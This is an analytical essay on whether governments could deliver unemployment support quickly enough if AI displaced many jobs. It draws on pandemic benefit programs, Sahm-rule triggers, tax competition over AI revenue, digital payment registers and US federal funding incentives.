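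Delivery can take so long that a program ends before it reaches people. In August 2020, President Trump announced a weekly supplement of $400 for the unemployed, with states paying $100 of it. The states had no money for their share, so the administration let them count ordinary benefits toward it, which caused more administrative problems. When the program ran out of money on September 5, fewer than half the states had it running. The CALP Network's *SPACE Drivers of Timely and Large-Scale Cash Responses to COVID-19*, which compares 53 low- and middle-income countries, reports that many recipients, often including most of the poor, are still waiting after the first payments go out.

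Suppose one country starts a good program on the day the job losses begin, and its full results take three years. Another government waits for them, then needs nine months to pass a law, about the average for infrastructure partnership laws in Latin America, and six months to start paying. Its workers get their first money after four years and three months. If AI eliminates a tenth of jobs over two years, everyone affected will be out of work before then. The share is 85% if the losses take five years and 28% if they take 15.

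This is close to the best case for learning because it doesn't count the time officials need to recognize the problem or the time politicians spend arguing about it. The pessimistic argument is therefore strong if governments insist on full results and the job losses take five years or less, but it fails if the losses take 15 years.

### The argument that governments could act in time

Optimists argue that governments can shorten or skip most of these delays in a crisis. Congress created three new unemployment programs within weeks of the first pandemic closures. Equitable Growth reports that the expansion to self-employed and gig workers raised the share of unemployed Americans receiving benefits to as much as 88%. Evermore puts the total at $850 billion for 53 million people.

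Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber note in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that Congress has added temporary weeks of benefits in every recession of the past 40 years, not just during the pandemic. By the end of 2009, workers in the states with the highest unemployment could claim benefits for up to 99 weeks, according to the research firm Mathematica. That is long enough to finish many kinds of retraining.

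Many governments would also need only to extend a benefit they already have. Schmitt and Obinger suggest that policies spread more easily when they fit a country's existing institutions and are not too complex. Adding weeks or money to an existing benefit meets both conditions, and during the pandemic it was faster than paying new recipients. But about half of all countries have no unemployment scheme to extend.

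Those countries could copy a simple cash payment before anyone had evaluated it. Such a payment has few rules to get wrong, and a government can find recipients without a register of the poor. The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Three ways governments expedited social payments during COVID* describes how Timor-Leste used its voter registration system, which had high sign-up rates after a recent election. Zimbabwe, where 90% of people had access to mobile money, paid into electronic wallets. But a voter roll does not show who has lost a job, so the government also has to pay many people who have not, and each payment will be small.

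The two arguments are mostly about different policies. Governments can enlarge existing benefits quickly, but they are slow to create permanent new ones, and slower still if they wait for proof that they work. Enlarging benefits might be enough if AI job loss lasted only a year or two. If it lasted longer, governments would have to legislate permanent benefits while the emergency measures were in place.

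### Job losses that may not look like a crisis

The optimistic argument also assumes that governments would see AI job loss as a crisis. New US unemployment claims ran at about 211,000 a week before the pandemic, peaked at about 30 times that in the spring of 2020, and, according to Evermore, are back to about the pre-pandemic level in 2026. The table shows what would happen if AI eliminated a tenth of jobs and everyone who lost one filed a claim, in addition to the usual number.

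| Jobs lost over | Extra claims a week | Total claims a week | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | about 159,000 | about 370,000 | 75% |
| 5 years | about 63,000 | about 275,000 | 30% |
| 15 years | about 21,000 | about 232,000 | 10% |

Even at the fastest of these speeds, weekly claims would reach only about half the pre-pandemic record, set in 1982. At the slowest, the increase could be mistaken for normal variation. The number of people without work would still keep growing, because few of them would find comparable jobs.

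Claims for unemployment benefits may understate the losses further. Monroe cites an analysis showing that claims have not risen with unemployment in 2026. She also cites government figures from 2022 in which almost three quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified for benefits did not apply. Stanford's *What should governments do about AI and jobs?* (2026) describes two panels in March 2026 where economists and former politicians worried that official statistics would come too late to guide decisions.

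If the shock hit all countries at once, there would also be few earlier results to learn from. The example above implies that a country could copy a fully tested program and have it paying out when its own job losses begin only if those losses started a little over four years after the first country's. Poorer countries with few office jobs might have that long, but rich countries probably would not.

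Permanent job losses would also need permanent funding, rather than the borrowing that paid for pandemic support. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one possible source, a plan in the US House of Representatives to tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The money would pay for jobs if AI caused mass unemployment.

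### Competition for investment

A government that taxes AI when other countries don't may worry that companies will invest elsewhere. A similar fear stopped almost every American state from adopting unemployment insurance before 1935, according to VCU Libraries' *Early History of Unemployment Insurance*.

How much a tax increase raises can depend on whether other countries adopt it too. Suppose AI companies earn $100 billion in a country that taxes their profits at 20%, which brings in $20 billion. The government wants to raise the rate to 30% to support displaced workers. If every country does the same, the companies gain nothing by moving their profits, and the government collects $30 billion. If it acts alone and 30% of the profits move abroad, it collects 30% of $70 billion, or $21 billion, so the increase raises $1 billion instead of $10 billion. If more than a third of the profits left,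 the government would collect less than it did at 20%.

Nobody has yet measured how much AI companies would relocate to avoid such a tax. Gilardi found no general race to the bottom in social protection, so governments may fear competition more than they need to. But in the 1930s, the fear that employers would leave was enough to stop the laws, whether or not they would have left.

A tax on data centers is fairly easy to avoid, because a company can build its next one in another country. A tax on AI services sold to local customers is harder to avoid, because the customers stay where they are. Broad taxes on income or consumption are harder still to avoid, though voters would notice them more. Competition for investment is therefore more likely to delay special taxes on the AI industry than to prevent support for workers altogether.

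Countries can reduce the problem by acting together. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, under which other countries can collect the tax that a low-tax country does not. A country then gains less by keeping its taxes low, much as American states gained nothing by refusing to adopt unemployment insurance after 1935. But the negotiations took years, and in January 2026 the participating countries exempted American multinationals from two of the main rules.

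### Triggers written in advance

Governments that have already decided what to do do not have to wait for a foreign example. At the Stanford panels, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, recommended working out in advance how to respond to different economic conditions. A trigger is the simplest way to do this.

The trigger has to respond early enough. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues point out that American unemployment did not cross the 6.5% threshold for extended benefits until October 2008, ten months into the recession. They tested an alternative trigger based on a rule by the economist Claudia Sahm, which uses the change in unemployment instead of its level. Benefits start when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months.

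The next table applies the Sahm rule to the three speeds of AI job loss and compares the results with the 8.5% threshold for 52 weeks of benefits in Ron Wyden's Senate bill. It assumes that unemployment starts at a steady 4.0% and that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work but finds none.

| A tenth of jobs lost over | Sahm rule met after | 8.5% unemployment reached after |
|---|---|---|
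| 2 years | 3 months | 11 months |
| 5 years | 5 months | 28 months |
| 15 years | 11 months | more than 7 years |

The Sahm rule would be met before most workers had used up 26 weeks of benefits, except at the slowest speed. But it depends on displaced workers continuing to look for work. At the slowest speed, if half of them stopped looking, unemployment would rise by only about 0.3 points a year, and the rule would never be met. A trigger based on the share of adults who have a job would count the people who had stopped looking, but population ageing would also affect it unless it covered only people of working age.

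Early triggers can also raise false alarms. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated 18 trigger designs on American data from 2001 to 2015. When the national Sahm rule was met, unemployment in individual states never fell over the next six months, and in about half the cases it rose by at least a percentage point. When they applied the rule to each state's own rate, unemployment often stayed level or fell afterwards, partly because early state figures are unreliable.

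For the same total cost, Congress's improvised extensions paid out when the job market was weaker, on average, than the automatic designs did, so the results do not show that triggers target benefits better than legislators do. But nobody could rely on the extensions, because emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again at the start of 2021. In January 2014, the maximum number of extra weeks dropped from 67 to zero.

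In simulations, automatic extensions of unemployment benefits would have cost about as much as the ones Congress passed. They look expensive because the Congressional Budget Office estimates a bill's cost against current law, which contains no future emergency extensions. This makes triggers hard to pass in good times, when a government can best prepare them. The simulations also cover only recessions. If AI job losses were permanent, a trigger might stay on for years and cost far more.

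Few governments used triggers during the pandemic. Gentilini finds that they mostly decided case by case whom to pay, how much and for how long, especially in poorer countries. He recommends pairing triggers with money set aside in advance and regularly testing how benefit systems would cope with a shock.

### Registers built before they are needed

A trigger only helps if the agency can pay people once the trigger is activated. The World Bank's *COVID-19 crisis showed future G2P payments should be digital* reports that countries with digital databases and data sharing reached 51% of their people on average with pandemic support, while countries that could not check applicants against such databases reached 16%. Richer and better-run countries are more likely to have good databases, so databases probably do not explain the whole gap.

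Thailand asked applicants only for a national identity number and a few personal details. Officials checked these against several databases and quickly approved more than half of the working-age population. The Philippines, by contrast, had an outdated registry and an unfinished identity system, so local officials had to collect data from 18 million households. Payments were late, and at least 5% of the entries were duplicates.

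Preparation can come too late and then be cut back, as happened in the United States. Congress gave states $1 billion to run their unemployment systems in March 2020, shortly before nearly all of their computer systems crashed. It provided another $2 billion for improvements a year later. According to Evermore, Congress halved the funding for this work in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that had already gone to the states.

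Eligibility rules can also make a benefit harder to deliver. The American program for self-employed workers paid only people who had lost work because of COVID-19. Several states asked for the reason only when people first applied. Months later, the Labor Department told those states that they needed a reason for every week. States then had to contact everyone they had paid that year, and anyone who did not reply counted as overpaid, even if the notice had never reached them. A benefit reserved for people displaced by AI would risk the same problem, and it would be harder to establish why someone had lost work. Evermore concludes that governments should repair the general system before a crisis instead of adding special programs during one.

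For AI job loss, the most useful preparation would probably be up-to-date monthly earnings records that include freelancers.

### Conditional funding

A higher level of government can speed up imitation by making delay expensive. The American payroll tax of 1935 is the clearest case. *Social Security 1935-1941* dates the last state approval to June 30, 1937, less than two years after the federal act. Designing the incentive took longer. Senator Robert Wagner had earlier introduced bills for a credit against federal income tax, but none came to a vote, according to the Social Security Administration's *Committee on Economic Security (CES)*. In February 1934 he and Representative David Lewis proposed a 5% payroll tax with a similar credit, but that bill also stalled.

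Congress tried a gentler incentive in 2009, when it offered states $7 billion to widen access to unemployment insurance. A state got a third of its share for counting workers' most recent wages when deciding who qualified for benefits. It got the rest if it also had two of four other reforms, such as extra weeks of benefits for people in training. NELP's *ARRA UI Modernization Report* (2015) finds that 39 of 51 jurisdictions took $4.4 billion over three years, and 35 of them changed their rules to get the money.

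Mathematica, which evaluated the reforms for the government, found that states' decisions often depended on whether the money exceeded the expected cost. A one-time payment of $100 million covers a reform that costs $15 million a year for less than seven years. The 1935 tax was harder to refuse because employers owed it every year.

Full federal funding also helped spread a trigger for extended unemployment benefits based on the total unemployment rate. From 2009 the federal government temporarily paid the whole cost of most extended benefits instead of half. The U.S. Department of Labor's *States' Decisions to Adopt Unemployment Compensation Provisions* (2016) reports that 39 of 53 jurisdictions had or adopted the trigger, including almost all of those that would have qualified for extended benefits under it. About half of states adopted it because of the funding, and another quarter already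 had it.

No world body can tax countries that refuse to protect their workers, so international lenders have to rely on loans and advice. These had mixed results with cash transfers and pension reform in Latin America. Countries also have to repay loans, so loans suit one-time costs, such as building a register, better than benefits that may have no end date.
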